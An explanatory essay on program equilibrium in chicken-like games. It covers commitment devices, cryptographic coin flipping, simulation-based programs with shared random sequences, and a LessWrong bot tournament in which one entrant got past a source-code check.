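1. a probability distribution over the four pairs of moves
2. a number between 0 and 1
3. a fallback move.

If both devices specify the same distribution, the rule adds the two numbers, keeps the fractional part of the sum and uses it to look up a pair of moves. Otherwise each player makes their fallback move.

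Suppose the players of Game B agree that player 1 should win 60% of the time. If the result is below 0.6, player 1 dares and player 2 yields. Otherwise, they swap roles. If they submit 0.8 and 0.7, the sum is 1.5, its fractional part is 0.5, and player 1 wins.

A wheel with the numbers from 0 to 1 around its rim illustrates why neither player can influence the odds. The first player's number turns the wheel by that fraction of a full circle, and the second player's number turns it further. If either number is uniformly random, the wheel is equally likely to stop anywhere, whatever the other player chose.

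Kalai and colleagues show that the contract also works with a finite set of numbers, which a computer can store, unlike every number between 0 and 1. If the players choose from n evenly spaced numbers, they can produce any distribution whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. With n = 2, this is the envelope contract again.

### What the device can achieve

Kalai and colleagues proved that their devices can support every payoff pair that is feasible and gives each player at least the minmax payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

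To prove it, choose any distribution with such payoffs. Both players name it, draw their numbers uniformly at random, and set their fallback move to the one that holds the other player to the minmax payoff. In chicken, that move is to dare. A player could try to gain by changing any part of the device:

- A different number changes nothing, because the other player's random number already makes every result equally likely.
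- A different distribution triggers the other player's fallback move, so the player who changed it gets at most the minmax payoff.
- A different fallback move has no effect while the distributions match.

No player can gain by changing its device, so the devices are in equilibrium. Every equilibrium gives each player at least its minmax payoff, because a player can refuse to name a distribution and play a move instead.

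In some games, the harshest punishment is a random mixture of moves. In those games, Kalai and colleagues have each player draw the fallback move before submitting the device, and they forbid devices that react to the other player's fallback move. Chicken doesn't need this precaution, because the harshest punishment is always to dare.

In Game B, the devices raise the best fair average from 2.25, the limit for fixed programs with separate random numbers, to 3. They do better because the players randomise earlier, when choosing which device to submit, and both devices can then use both numbers.

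Like Tennenholtz's three-line program, the devices can give players more than a mediator who makes private recommendations can. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players can fight or relinquish. Each gets 2 if both fight, a lone fighter gets 10 while the other gets nothing, and both get nothing if both relinquish. Fighting is better whatever the other does, so no player would follow a recommendation to relinquish, and every correlated equilibrium gives each player 2. A contract that picks the lone fighter by a fair draw gives each player 5 on average. Neither gains by refusing to sign, because the opponent would then fight and the refuser would get at most 2.

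### Why the players must choose blind

Two programs can carry their numbers in their source code:

```
NUMBER = 1
IF opponent's code is not the same as mine, apart from a 1 or 2 in its first line, THEN dare, STOP
IF the two numbers match THEN player 1 dares, player 2 yields
ELSE player 2 dares, player 1 yields
```

Each player tosses a coin to decide whether to submit this text with a 1 or a 2 in the first line. Once both players have submitted, the programs can safely read each other's numbers. A program that calculated its number from its opponent's code would fail the check in the second line, and the opponent would dare.

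If player 2 can read player 1's program before choosing a number, player 2 can pick the other one and win every time. The fallback move does not prevent this, because player 2's program passes the check. The players therefore have to submit at the same time, or hide their numbers until both have chosen.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, showed how two people can do this without envelopes. Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob does not want to call heads and then hear Alice announce that it was tails. In Blum's solution, Alice commits to a secret number, Bob guesses a property of it, and Alice then reveals it:

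1. Bob multiplies two large secret primes and sends Alice the product n.
2. Alice picks a random number x, divides x² by n and sends Bob the remainder.
3. Bob guesses which of two types x belongs to.
4. Alice reveals x, and both can check whether Bob was right.

The type of x is its Jacobi symbol, +1 or −1, which anyone can calculate quickly without knowing the primes. If both primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, exactly half of the numbers Alice could have squared to get her message have type +1 and the other half have type −1.

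In a small example, n = 7 × 11 = 77. If Alice picks 10, she sends 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. The numbers 10, 32, 45 and 67 all give this remainder; 10 and 67 have the symbol +1, while 32 and 45 have the symbol −1. Bob knows the primes and can list all four numbers, but he still has only an even chance of guessing which symbol Alice's number has.

Alice cannot change her number after hearing Bob's guess, because she would need a number of the other type, such as 45. Finding one would let her factor n, since 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77. Factoring 77 is easy, so Blum proposed using the product of two 80-digit primes as n. In 1980, 1,000 of the best supercomputers could not have factored such a number in five years. Players today would need much larger primes.

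In chicken, Bob could dare if he guessed right and yield if he guessed wrong, while Alice did the opposite.

Kalai and colleagues suggest another method that suits readable programs. Each player openly submits a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes. The contract compares the number of primes instead of a 1 or 2. As far as anyone knows, only the player who made a suitably large integer can tell how many primes went into it, and that player can prove the number by revealing them. The integer can therefore appear in the program's text, as long as the primes do not.

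This version needs protection against copying. Player 1, who wins on a match, could wait for player 2's integer and submit the same one without knowing its factors. When player 2 revealed the primes, player 1 could repeat them and claim the win. The contract can prevent this by rejecting identical integers.

### When the loser hangs up

In Blum's method, Alice knows the result as soon as she hears Bob's guess. If she has lost, she can hang up before revealing her number. Blum proposed that both sign their messages, so that a judge could order them to finish. The judge's procedure was simple enough for a computer to follow.

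Without a judge, Bob has to decide what to do when Alice disappears. If he tosses a new coin and announces the result, she can get a second chance by disappearing whenever she loses the first toss. This raises her chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4 and her average payoff in chicken from 3 to 4.

The players can reduce this advantage by exchanging more messages, but Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that they cannot eliminate it. The proof covers methods in which each side always ends up with a result, even if the other quits, and the two results always match if neither quits. In any such method with r rounds of messages, one side can shift the probabilities of the other's result by at least 1/(8r + 2). This minimum is about 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds and 0.12 with 100.

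The proof is based on what each side would output if the other went silent. These default results are independent before the first message and must be the same by the end, so some message in between must bring them closer to agreement. The side sending that message can gain by first calculating its own default result, then sending the message if it likes that result and quitting immediately otherwise. Cleve listed 4r + 1 strategies for quitting, most of them of this kind, and showed that their average effect is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one of them must have an effect that large.

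For a long time, the best known methods allowed a much larger shift, proportional to 1/√r. Players can keep the shift to that size by repeating Blum's toss many times and taking the majority result. Moran, Naor and Segev's *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* later introduced a method that limits the shift to about 1/(4r), roughly twice Cleve's minimum.

Chicken players can avoid the problem because they do not need a fair result after someone quits. They can agree that whoever quits loses, and the other player can punish quitting by daring, as in the encrypted draw. Alice then gains nothing by quitting after she loses, and gives up a payoff of 5 if she quits after she wins.

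*Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) explains that Blum originally had in mind the kind of fairness where a cheat may be able to change the odds, but not in their own favour. Cleve's theorem does not rule this out for two players who want opposite results. Cleve's quitter can always push the result in some direction, but under this rule only towards their own defeat.

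The players must still agree about who quit. Chung and colleagues assume that everyone posts messages on a public board, such as a blockchain, where anyone can see that a message is missing. They also note that even Cleve's stricter fairness is easy to achieve if messages are truly simultaneous. Sealed envelopes work like simultaneous messages, provided that someone opens both.

The problem is harder with more than two players because they can form coalitions. Chung and colleagues proved that if at least two players favour each of two results, no method can stop every coalition from profiting by cheating. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) presents methods that deter some coalitions containing a majority of the players, whatever results the players prefer.

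### Four programs that meet a coin

Once the players have a fair coin, from whatever source, they still have to choose a fallback move. Four simple programs show what depends on this choice:

- The blind follower obeys the coin, whoever the opponent is.
- The soft follower obeys the coin if the opponent is a follower of any kind, and otherwise yields.
- The firm follower obeys the coin if the opponent is a follower of any kind, and otherwise dares.
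- The darer always dares.

The table gives the average payoff of the program on the left against each opponent. It applies to both Game A and Game B, because no two of these programs ever yield at the same time.

| | Against blind | Against soft | Against firm | Against darer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Soft follower | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Firm follower | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
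| Darer | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Followers average 3 against each other. The darer averages 2.5 against the blind follower, because they crash whenever the coin tells the follower to dare and the darer gets 5 the rest of the time. The darer always gets 5 against the soft follower and 0 against the firm one.

Any pair of followers is stable if each is blind or firm. A player who switched to the darer would drop from 3 to 2.5 or 0, and no other program would earn more than 3. A soft follower paired with any follower is unstable, because the soft follower's opponent could switch to the darer and get 5. Two darers are also unstable, because either player would do better by switching to the soft follower.

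The remaining stable pair is a darer and a soft follower. The darer's player already gets the highest payoff in the game. The other player gets 1, which is the most any program can earn against a darer.

Blind followers are stable without any threat, for the same reason that drivers obey a traffic light. The players need a threat only if they want to both yield in Game A.

### How firm the fallback has to be

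Against a darer, the soft follower gets 1, the blind follower 0.5 and the firm follower 0. If one opponent in ten is a darer and the rest are followers, the three programs average 2.8, 2.75 and 2.7. The soft follower does best as long as the number of darers stays fixed, but a player who expects to meet soft followers has an incentive to submit a darer.

A player who is unsure whether the opponent will submit a soft or a blind follower does better by daring if the chance of a soft one is above 20%. If the opponent's follower is either soft or firm, that chance has to be above 60%. The firm fallback therefore makes daring a much worse bet, even though a blind follower is enough for a stable pair.

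A program can also randomise its fallback move. If it yields to a darer with probability w, the darer averages 5w and the program averages w. The darer gains nothing over following the coin as long as 5w is no more than 3, so the program can yield up to 60% of the time. At 60%, it averages 0.6 against a darer, slightly more than the blind follower does.

This works only if the opponent cannot predict the fallback draw. An opponent that could predict it would dare when the program was about to yield and yield when the program was about to dare, averaging 5w + (1 − w). To keep this average at or below 3, the program can yield at most half the time. A program whose random numbers the opponent can read must therefore yield less often in its fallback than one that can keep them private.

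In Game A, the same reasoning applies to an agreement in which both programs yield and get 4. The players have more to lose by refusing, so a milder threat is enough. A program can yield to refusers up to 80% of the time if its draw is private, and up to 75% if the opponent can predict it.

A firm fallback does the most harm when two well-meaning players submit programs that do not recognise each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, report an objection by Peters and Szentes that programs like those in Kalai and colleagues' theorem cooperate only with the exact programs used in the equilibrium. The devices do tolerate some variety, because only the distributions have to match. But if one player names a draw with odds of 50 to 50 and the other names 51 to 49, both fall back on daring and crash. Soft followers with the same mismatch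 would both yield and get 4 each in Game A and 2 each in Game B.

### Why unfair equilibria remain

The folk theorem covers unfair contracts as well as fair ones. In Game B, a contract that lets player 1 win with probability p gives player 1 an average of 1 + 4p and player 2 an average of 5 − 4p. If p is 0.9, they get 4.6 and 1.4. Player 2 would prefer a fair draw, but a player who refuses the contract faces an opponent who dares, and gets at most 1. Both averages are at least 1 for every p between 0 and 1, so each of these contracts is an equilibrium if both players expect it.

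The players therefore have to agree on a contract before they submit anything. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stack of possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They expect people who can talk beforehand to manage this fairly often, but the players still have conflicting interests in which contract to choose. If each insists on a contract that gives them 90% of the wins, their programs reject each other and crash. Each would rather accept the other's contract and get 1.4 than crash, but would like the other to give in first. Choosing a contract is therefore a game much like chicken.

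Whoever supplies the contracts could offer only fair ones. Kalai and colleagues mention that a set of devices could be designed to support only efficient or fair outcomes. This would remove the 90% contract, but not all exploitation, because their devices are voluntary and a player can always ignore the contracts and choose a move directly. If player 1 dares and player 2 yields, neither can gain by being the only one to sign a contract, and player 1 still gets 5 while player 2 gets 1.

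## Programs that simulate each other with a shared random sequence

A program that recognises its partner by comparing texts can fail because of a trivial difference in wording. Suppose one player of Game A submits "if the two programs are the same, yield, otherwise dare" and the other submits "if the two programs differ, dare, otherwise yield". The rules mean the same thing, but the texts differ, so both players dare and crash. Caspar Oesterheld gave the prisoner's dilemma version of this example in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Players can avoid the problem by agreeing on a text beforehand, but if they write their programs separately, perhaps at different times, they will rarely write the same one.

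A program can instead simulate its opponent and respond to the resulting move. Differences in spacing and variable names then don't matter, because the program responds the same way to opponents that act alike.

Another approach is to search for a proof of what the opponent will do. Duclaux and colleagues do this, partly because programs that naively simulate each other can run forever, and they had a computer check every outcome they report. But proofs about a large neural network may be infeasible, as Cooper and colleagues point out, while running one is easy. Players can also use different approaches. Oesterheld showed that, in the prisoner's dilemma, several proof-based programs cooperate with a simulation-based one. The program that accepts only exact copies of itself cooperates with none of these programs.

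### A random way out of the loop

The obvious simulating program runs its opponent and copies the move. Two such programs never finish, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke the loop by having the program sometimes act without looking. Adapted to chicken, it has two lines:

```
WITH probability ε: yield, STOP
run opponent's program on my code, and make the same move
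```

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The last level yields and every level above it copies that move, so both programs yield. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or nine if ε is 0.1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

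In Game A each player gets 4, and neither can gain by switching as long as ε is at most 2/3. If the opponent dares with a small probability p, the program dares with probability (1 − ε)p. The opponent gains 1 point when it dares and the program yields, and loses 3 when it yields and the program dares. With ε = 0.1, it loses 2.7 points for every point it gains. An opponent that always dares averages only 0.5, because the program yields to it one time in ten.

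The same program fails in Game B. Compared with mutual yielding, daring against a yielder now gains 3 points, while yielding to a darer loses only 1. An opponent that dares 29% of the time averages 2.31 points, more than the 2 it would get by always yielding. The program punishes daring by daring itself, but it simulates the opponent with fresh random numbers, so it often dares in games where the opponent yields.

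Judging opponents by their behaviour also means missing some easy gains. Oesterheld's program yields to an opponent that always yields, and gets 4 in Game A where daring would get 5. Filan found this sad. Oesterheld replied that the yielding program may have come from a player who picks at random from a hierarchy of programs, each of which checks how its opponent treats the program below it. The others would then punish a program that dares against the simplest one. This is a good reason to yield to a player who knows the theory, but a weak one if the player has simply written a bad program.

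A more serious limitation is that each level can start only one simulation. A program that also looked at its own earlier move, or further back, would have to start two or more. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, calculates that a program simulating n opponents starts n(1 − ε) further calls on average. If that number is above 1, the calls multiply faster than they stop. With two simulations per level and ε = 0.1, Cooper and colleagues' formula implies that the process finishes only one time in nine.

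### How a shared sequence sets the depth

Cooper and colleagues solved this problem by making all the simulations stop together. In their version, both programs receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, called r here. Each program also has a private list. The program for each player works like this:

```
T = how many numbers in r come before the first one below ε
FOR t = 1 TO T
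    FOR each player j
        move[j, t] = output of j's program, run on r without its first T + 1 − t numbers
PLAY policy(all moves from steps 1 to T)
```

The first line replaces the repeated random exits with a single reading of the list. T is 0 with probability ε, 1 with probability (1 − ε)ε, and so on. This is also the distribution of the number of rounds already played when a repeated game ends with probability ε after each round.

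The loops then build up a history of play. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.81. The first number below 0.1 is in third place, so T is 2, and the program runs both players' programs, including its own, at two earlier steps:

| | Numbers removed | List begins | T for programs that receive this list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2 | 0.04, 0.81 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 1 | 0.35, 0.04 | 1 |
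| Real move | 0 | 0.62, 0.35 | 2 |

At step 1 the programs immediately read a number below ε, so they act without running anything. At step 2 they run only step 1. Every call works on a shorter list than the call that made it, and all of them reach the 0.04 at the same point in the shared sequence. A shortened list has the same probability distribution as a fresh one, so a program cannot determine from its list whether its move is real or part of a simulation. Similarly, players in a repeated game with a random end don't know which round is the last.

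The last line applies a policy, which is a rule for choosing a move based on the history, like a strategy in a repeated game. If T is 0, the history is empty and the policy gives the opening move. The policy may also use the first number in r as a shared coin.

### The flag on private randomness

If a call in the fourth line simulates a program that reads its private random numbers, the call returns a flag instead of a move. It does this even if the numbers don't affect the move, because no general procedure can determine whether a program's output depends on them. Passing the numbers on to another simulation doesn't count as reading them.

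The flag ensures that no simulated result depends on private numbers, so both programs compute the same history. A policy can then treat a flag as an offence and punish it. Without the flag, player 1's program would have to feed its own private numbers to every program it simulated, and player 2's program would do the same with different numbers, so the two could compute different histories. The simulated moves would also share a source of randomness that the real moves do not.

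Filan objected that what players do with private randomness is their own business. Oesterheld called the point reasonable, and thought that whether to punish private randomization should depend on how much harm it can do in the game being played. If both programs are supposed to yield in Game A, a program that secretly tosses a coin and sometimes dares would escape blame unless the policy punished the toss. But if the programs take turns in Game B, a program that randomly departs from the schedule lowers its own player's payoff, so the others can ignore it.

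### Halting and running time

Cooper and colleagues proved that programs of this kind finish with probability 1, even if each uses a different ε. The program with the smallest ε has the largest T, and each call lowers that number by at least one, so the calls must end.

The programs also finish against other kinds of opponent if the opponent makes a finite number of calls, never directly runs itself on the current players' programs, and removes at most some fixed number of entries from the list each time. Two further technical conditions apply. The opponent may remove no entries, in which case it can run the program on the full list and learn the move the program is about to make, unless that move depends on private numbers. Knowing the move doesn't help against a program that takes turns, because the opponent's best reply is already the move the schedule assigns.

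These programs finish with probability 1, but they can take a long time. When two of them meet, each sets off 3ᵀ − 1 calls, including calls made inside other calls. For ε = 0.1, the average value of T is 9, which gives 19,682 calls. Cooper and colleagues showed that the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below 1/2. But nearly all these calls are repeats, so a program that stores and reuses each result has to work out at most 2T of them, or 18 when T is 9. The expected running time is then finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, as long as the policies run reasonably fast.

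### Which payoffs the programs can reach

When the programs share ε, each player's expected payoff exactly equals its average payoff in a repeated game with discount factor δ = 1 − ε. This holds even if one player switches to any other program that finishes.

Results about repeated chicken therefore apply here too. In Game A, two players can keep yielding to each other if a player who dares must afterwards yield forever while the other dares. This threat works in repeated play when δ is at least 1/4, so it works here when ε is at most 3/4. Each player gets 4, as with Tennenholtz's three-line program, but the two programs no longer need to have identical text.

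Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these programs. Any payoffs that the players could reach with a shared random signal, and that give each player more than their minmax payoff, can be achieved in equilibrium if the common ε is small enough. The proof uses a fixed schedule of moves that gives the chosen payoffs on average. At every point in the schedule, the remaining moves are worth nearly the same to each player, so no player has reason to leave partway through. The others punish the first player who departs from the schedule.

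In Game B, this covers the same splits of the wins, fair and unfair, as the contracts with sealed numbers, except the two where one player always wins. Oesterheld told Filan about having very mixed feelings about folk theorems because they also allow many outcomes that are bad for somebody, although game theorists often treat them as good news.

### Taking turns inside one game

Chicken players who meet only once can now take turns. Their programs use the depth T as the round number: if T is even, player 1 dares and player 2 yields, and if T is odd, they swap. T is even with probability

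ε + ε(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε)⁴ + … = 1/(2 − ε).

With ε = 0.1 this is 52.6%, so in Game B player 1 averages 3.11 and player 2 averages 2.89. Agents that alternate in a repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9 get the same payoffs. Lowering ε to 0.01 narrows the gap, with averages of 3.01 and 2.99, but raises the average depth from 9 to 99. Alternatively, the players can keep ε at 0.1 and apply the Thue–Morse order to T, which reduces the gap to about 0.001.

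A program that follows this rule unconditionally doesn't need to run simulations, because it only has to count the numbers before the first one below ε. The arrangement is still stable, for the same reason that rotation is stable in ordinary repeated play.

Simulation is useful when a player wants a firm fallback, such as daring against anyone who refuses to take turns. To apply that fallback sensibly, a program must be able to recognise an opponent that takes turns, even if it has never seen that opponent's text. The simulated history shows whether the opponent keeps to the schedule. Suppose the policy is to take turns until the opponent dares out of turn, and then to dare at every later step. An opponent that always dares gets 0 as player 2, because its first move is already out of turn. As player 1 it averages 0.5, because its first move is on schedule and it doesn't dare out of turn until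 step 2. Against a program that takes turns no matter what the opponent does, the same opponent would average 2.63 as player 1 and 2.37 as player 2.

A firm fallback requires more running time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for at most one second and turns uncooperative if the time runs out. A smaller ε makes the split fairer but makes such time limits more dangerous. If a chicken program gave up and dared whenever T reached 50, this would happen in 0.5% of games with ε = 0.1 and in 60% of games with ε = 0.01.

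### What the programs still have to agree on

Matching by behaviour works when the programs are worded differently, but not when their rules differ. If player 1's program gives player 1 the even depths and player 2's program gives player 1 the odd ones, they crash whenever T is even and both yield whenever T is odd. In Game B each would average about 0.95.

The programs also need the same ε. If one uses 0.1 and the other 0.2, a random number such as 0.15 ends the count for one but not the other. Their depths then agree on who dares in only 74% of games. The programs crash in 12% of games if player 2 has the larger ε, and in 15% if player 1 does. A firm fallback would make this worse, since each program would find apparent offences in the simulated history.

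Finally, both programs have to read the same list. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources of random numbers and many ways of turning them into a list, so it isn't obvious which ones two people writing programs separately would choose. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback that the original program avoids by using only private randomness. A player can still read the opponent's code to check ε and the source of random numbers before relying on them, but this brings back some of the dependence on the code's text that simulation was meant to remove.

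### Separate lists bring back the crashes

Suppose the two programs follow the same rule, with ε = 0.1, but each counts T on its own private list. Each would find a perfect rotation in its own simulations. Their real moves, however, would be independent:

| | Shared list | Separate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 dares | 52.6% | 27.7% |
| Only player 2 dares | 47.4% | 22.4% |
| Both dare | 0% | 24.9% |
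| Both yield | 0% | 24.9% |
| Average payoffs in Game B | 3.11 and 2.89 | 2.11 and 1.90 |

Oesterheld told Filan that without shared randomness, the back-and-forth in each program's simulation is "complete fiction". The players also lose their reason to yield. In Game B an agent should yield only if its opponent dares at least 75% of the time, but each opponent dares only about half the time. Player 1 would average a payoff of 2.63 by always daring.

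No better rule can match a shared coin in Game B, because two fixed programs that randomise separately can average at most 2.25 each, compared with 3 for the coin. Cooper and colleagues worked out which outcomes their programs can support with private lists. Applying their conditions to Game B shows that equal programs can support any probability of daring from just above 1/4 up to the mixed equilibrium's 3/4, but none below 1/4. If each program dares at just over a quarter of the steps in its own simulated game, the average can be as close to 2.25 as the players like.

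In Game A, the players lose nothing by using private lists, because their best fair outcome is for both to yield, which doesn't require coordinated random draws. An opponent that dares with a small probability q gains about q(T − R), where T is again the payoff for daring against a yielder. The program punishes this by daring with nearly the same probability, but usually in another game, so the opponent loses about q(R − S) on average from yielding to a darer. Mutual yielding holds when R − S is larger than T − R, or equivalently when 2R > T + S. Private lists can therefore support mutual yielding exactly in those versions of chicken where it beats taking turns, leaving aside the borderline case.

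### A limit on all simulation without shared randomness

A more sophisticated program might do better with private lists, for example by simulating its opponent many times. Cooper and colleagues therefore studied all programs that use their opponent's code only by running it, which they call simulationist programs. A simulationist program may run its opponent only against other simulationist programs. Otherwise it could get information about the opponent's text indirectly, from the opponent's response to a third program that compares texts.

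They proved that each simulationist program in effect has its own depth and can react only to what others do at smaller depths. A player could therefore exploit the arrangement by departing from it only at large depths.

The argument shows, for example, why no simulationist programs with private lists can keep both players yielding in Game B. Suppose player 1's program starts daring at depth t and beyond, which it reaches with probability p. Player 2's program can respond only at depth t + 1 and beyond, which it reaches with probability d. The draws are independent, so player 1 averages

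2 + 3p − d − 4pd.

To keep this at or below 2, d must be at least 3p/(1 + 4p), which is close to 3p when p is small. So player 2's program would have to reach depth t + 1 more often than player 1's program reaches depth t. By the same reasoning with the players swapped, player 1's program would have to reach depth t + 2 more often still. That is impossible, since a program cannot reach a greater depth more often than a smaller one. Comparing the programs' texts, as Tennenholtz's exact matching does, can support mutual yielding in Game B even though running them can't.

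In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates share 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who tries to run off with more gets 14, unless the other two both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate runs off with probability 3/4, using a private random number that stays the same through all the simulations. Each of the others independently notices with probability at most 3/4, so they both hire the lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The cheat then averages 10.75. If they punish by running off with gold themselves, the cheat still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues extended this argument to all simulationist programs, proving that simulation without shared randomness cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. With a shared random sequence, all three would notice together, and the payoff of 10 each is an equilibrium.

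For two players the question is partly open. Their obstacle does not rule out outcomes that are efficient in a fairly strong sense and give both players more than the minmax payoff, but nobody has shown that simulationist programs can always reach them. Oesterheld listed this as an open problem in 2026, along with a folk theorem for proof-based programs that share random numbers.

### Building the list from seeds

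Players without a trusted public source can make the shared list themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest in an appendix that each player write a random seed, such as a string of k bits, into their program. The programs compare the seeds bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. They then feed the result to a generator that expands it into a long list. As with the sealed numbers, the combined seed is random if at least one player picks a seed at random, provided that the players choose before seeing each other's seeds.

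Two programs that carry their own seeds also don't need an outside random source that both can see. *Dicey Games* (2026), which studies zero-sum games where each player can see only some of the random sources, argues that shared randomness that everyone can see is rarely realistic. Such randomness can weaken privacy or open unintended channels of communication.

But a finite seed can produce only a finite number of lists, and one of these has the greatest depth. When a program reaches this depth, its move must be real, because no deeper program exists that could be simulating it, so it can depart from the arrangement without punishment. With seeds of 10 bits, a player of Game A could generate all 1,024 lists, find the deepest and submit a program that dares only there. It would gain 1 point about once in 1,024 games. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds will make the search require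 too much computation, and note that the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the seeds get longer. They leave the details to future work.

A program that can detect that it has reached the greatest depth is like a player who knows that the current round is the last. As in repeated play, this can undermine mutual yielding in Game A, but it does not undermine a rotation.

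## A tournament of bots that checked each other's source code

In October 2020, players in a tournament on the forum LessWrong tried to enforce turn-taking by having their programs compare source code. The user lsusr ran the tournament and set out its rules in *The Darwin Game* (2020). Zvi Mowshowitz had played an earlier version in a college class, where the programs could not read each other.

### The rules

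Each entrant submitted a program, or bot, and started with 100 copies of it in a common pool. In every round, lsusr's software paired the copies at random, and each pair played 100 turns. Entrants knew only that the number of turns would be between 100 and 1,000. On each turn, both bots claimed a whole number from 0 to 5 at the same time. If the claims added up to 5 or less, each bot scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored anything.

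After each round, an entrant whose copies had earned 10% of all the points got 10% of the next round's pool. Small advantages therefore compounded, and weak bots died out. Each entrant aimed to have as many copies as possible at the end.

A pair can earn at most 5 points a turn, and two whole numbers that add up to 5 are never equal. To share the points fairly without wasting any, the bots can take turns claiming 3 and 2, which gives each of them 250 points over 100 turns. A bot that met a copy of itself got this score automatically.

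One commenter remarked that serious bots generally needed only the claims 2 and 3. With those two moves the game is close to chicken, where claiming 3 is daring and claiming 2 is yielding:

| | Column claims 2 | Column claims 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Row claims 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Row claims 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

As in Game B, taking turns beats mutual yielding, because the pair collects 5 points instead of 4. But a bot that claims 2 gets 2 whatever the other bot does, so S equals R, whereas in chicken S is lower than R.

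The scoring is a bigger difference, because points in the tournament mattered only relative to other entrants' points. A bot could therefore gain by crashing if this kept a rival from growing. A bot that always claims 3 never scores less than its opponent. Mowshowitz's *the darwin pregame* explains that this matters most near the end, when only a few entrants are left.

### Reading and running the opponent's code

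Bots could call a function that returned their opponent's source code as text. RaterBot counted the 2s and 3s in that text to estimate how aggressive the opponent was. AbstractSpyTreeBot ran the opponent's code to predict its next claim.

Running an opponent's code was risky because lsusr disqualified any bot that crashed or got stuck, even if the code it was simulating had caused the problem, and allowed bots to attack their simulators. *The Darwin Game—Rounds 1 to 2* (2020) describes one such attack by a player called Measure. When AbstractSpyTreeBot simulated MeasureBot, MeasureBot's code searched for the program running it and replaced that program's method for choosing moves with one that always claimed 0. MeasureBot could then claim 5 on every turn and win 500 to 0. In Cooper and colleagues' theory of programs that simulate each other, a simulation only returns an output and cannot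 change the program running it.

### The clones

A player called Vanilla_cabs proposed a safer use of the opponent's code. Members of a group would all submit a bot called CloneBot, which would check whether its opponent had the same code and, if so, take turns with it. "No way to cheat that!" Vanilla_cabs wrote. The clones would sometimes give way to outsiders in the first ten rounds, then try to drive them out by becoming steadily greedier until round 60.

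The members would have tied if their code had been identical, so each could add a function of their own, called the payload, which the bot would run only from round 90, when the truce ended. The check ignored what the payload did. Two members used theirs for a secret pact, under which their bots would recognise each other by a phrase in the code and keep cooperating after the truce.

The payloads also provided the labels that lsusr had refused to supply, which the bots needed to decide who claimed 3 first. Vanilla_cabs's rule compared the lengths of the two payloads. If the difference in length and the round number were both odd or both even, the bot with the shorter payload went first. Otherwise, the bot with the longer one did. With payloads of 300 and 305 characters, for example, the bot with the shorter payload went first in odd rounds and the other bot went first in even rounds. Members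 could avoid ties by adding their names as comments.

Clones could therefore take turns from the start, without the random draws that unlabeled agents need. Since lsusr chose an even number of turns, each clone in a pair got 250 points no matter which went first.

### How one bot passed the check

Ten players joined the group, including Vanilla_cabs. Eight submitted clones, one submitted nothing, and one, called Multicore, submitted an imitation.

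Others had considered cheating too. In an early version of the code, a member could add functions after the payload that replaced parts of the shared code. Vanilla_cabs later explained that the weakness was a test of whom to trust. Lanrian reported it, while philh and Taleuntum noticed it and kept quiet because they hoped to use it. After Vanilla_cabs fixed it, neither found another weakness to use, and both submitted working clones.

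For the final check, everything before the payload had to match the opponent's code line by line after some tidying of the text. Every line of the payload also had to begin with at least eight spaces, which kept the payload inside its own function.

Multicore found that the check and the programming language, Python, split text into lines differently. The check used a standard function that also starts a new line at an obscure character called the group separator, which Python does not treat as a line break. Python ignores comments, which run to the end of a line. Starting from a comment partway through the shared code, Multicore replaced every line break before the payload with a group separator.

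The check divided the altered text into the usual lines and found a match, but Python treated the same text as one long comment and skipped it. Python then ran Multicore's instructions in the payload in every round, instead of only after round 90. Multicore spent more than eight hours finding the trick, including time spent reading Python's source code.

The resulting bot, EarlyBirdMimicBot, took turns with the clones as the shared code prescribed but did not follow their plan to drive out everyone else. It cooperated with outsiders that would cooperate, and in early rounds it gave way to bots that kept claiming 3.

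Measure had publicly asked the members how surprised they would be if someone got around the check. Before the results came out, philh estimated a 5% chance that a recognised clone would act differently.

### Who won

The official run had 54 bots, many of them simple ones that lsusr had added. *The Darwin Game—Conclusion* (2020) reports that EarlyBirdMimicBot won and eventually filled the whole pool:

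| Round | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | MeasureBot takes the lead |
| 21–40 | EarlyBirdMimicBot overtakes it |
| 43–49 | All eight clones die out |
| 436 | MeasureBot dies out |
| 579 | Mowshowitz's BendBot dies out |
| 1208 | The last rival, Insub's CooperateBot, dies out |

The clones never reached round 90, so their payloads never ran.

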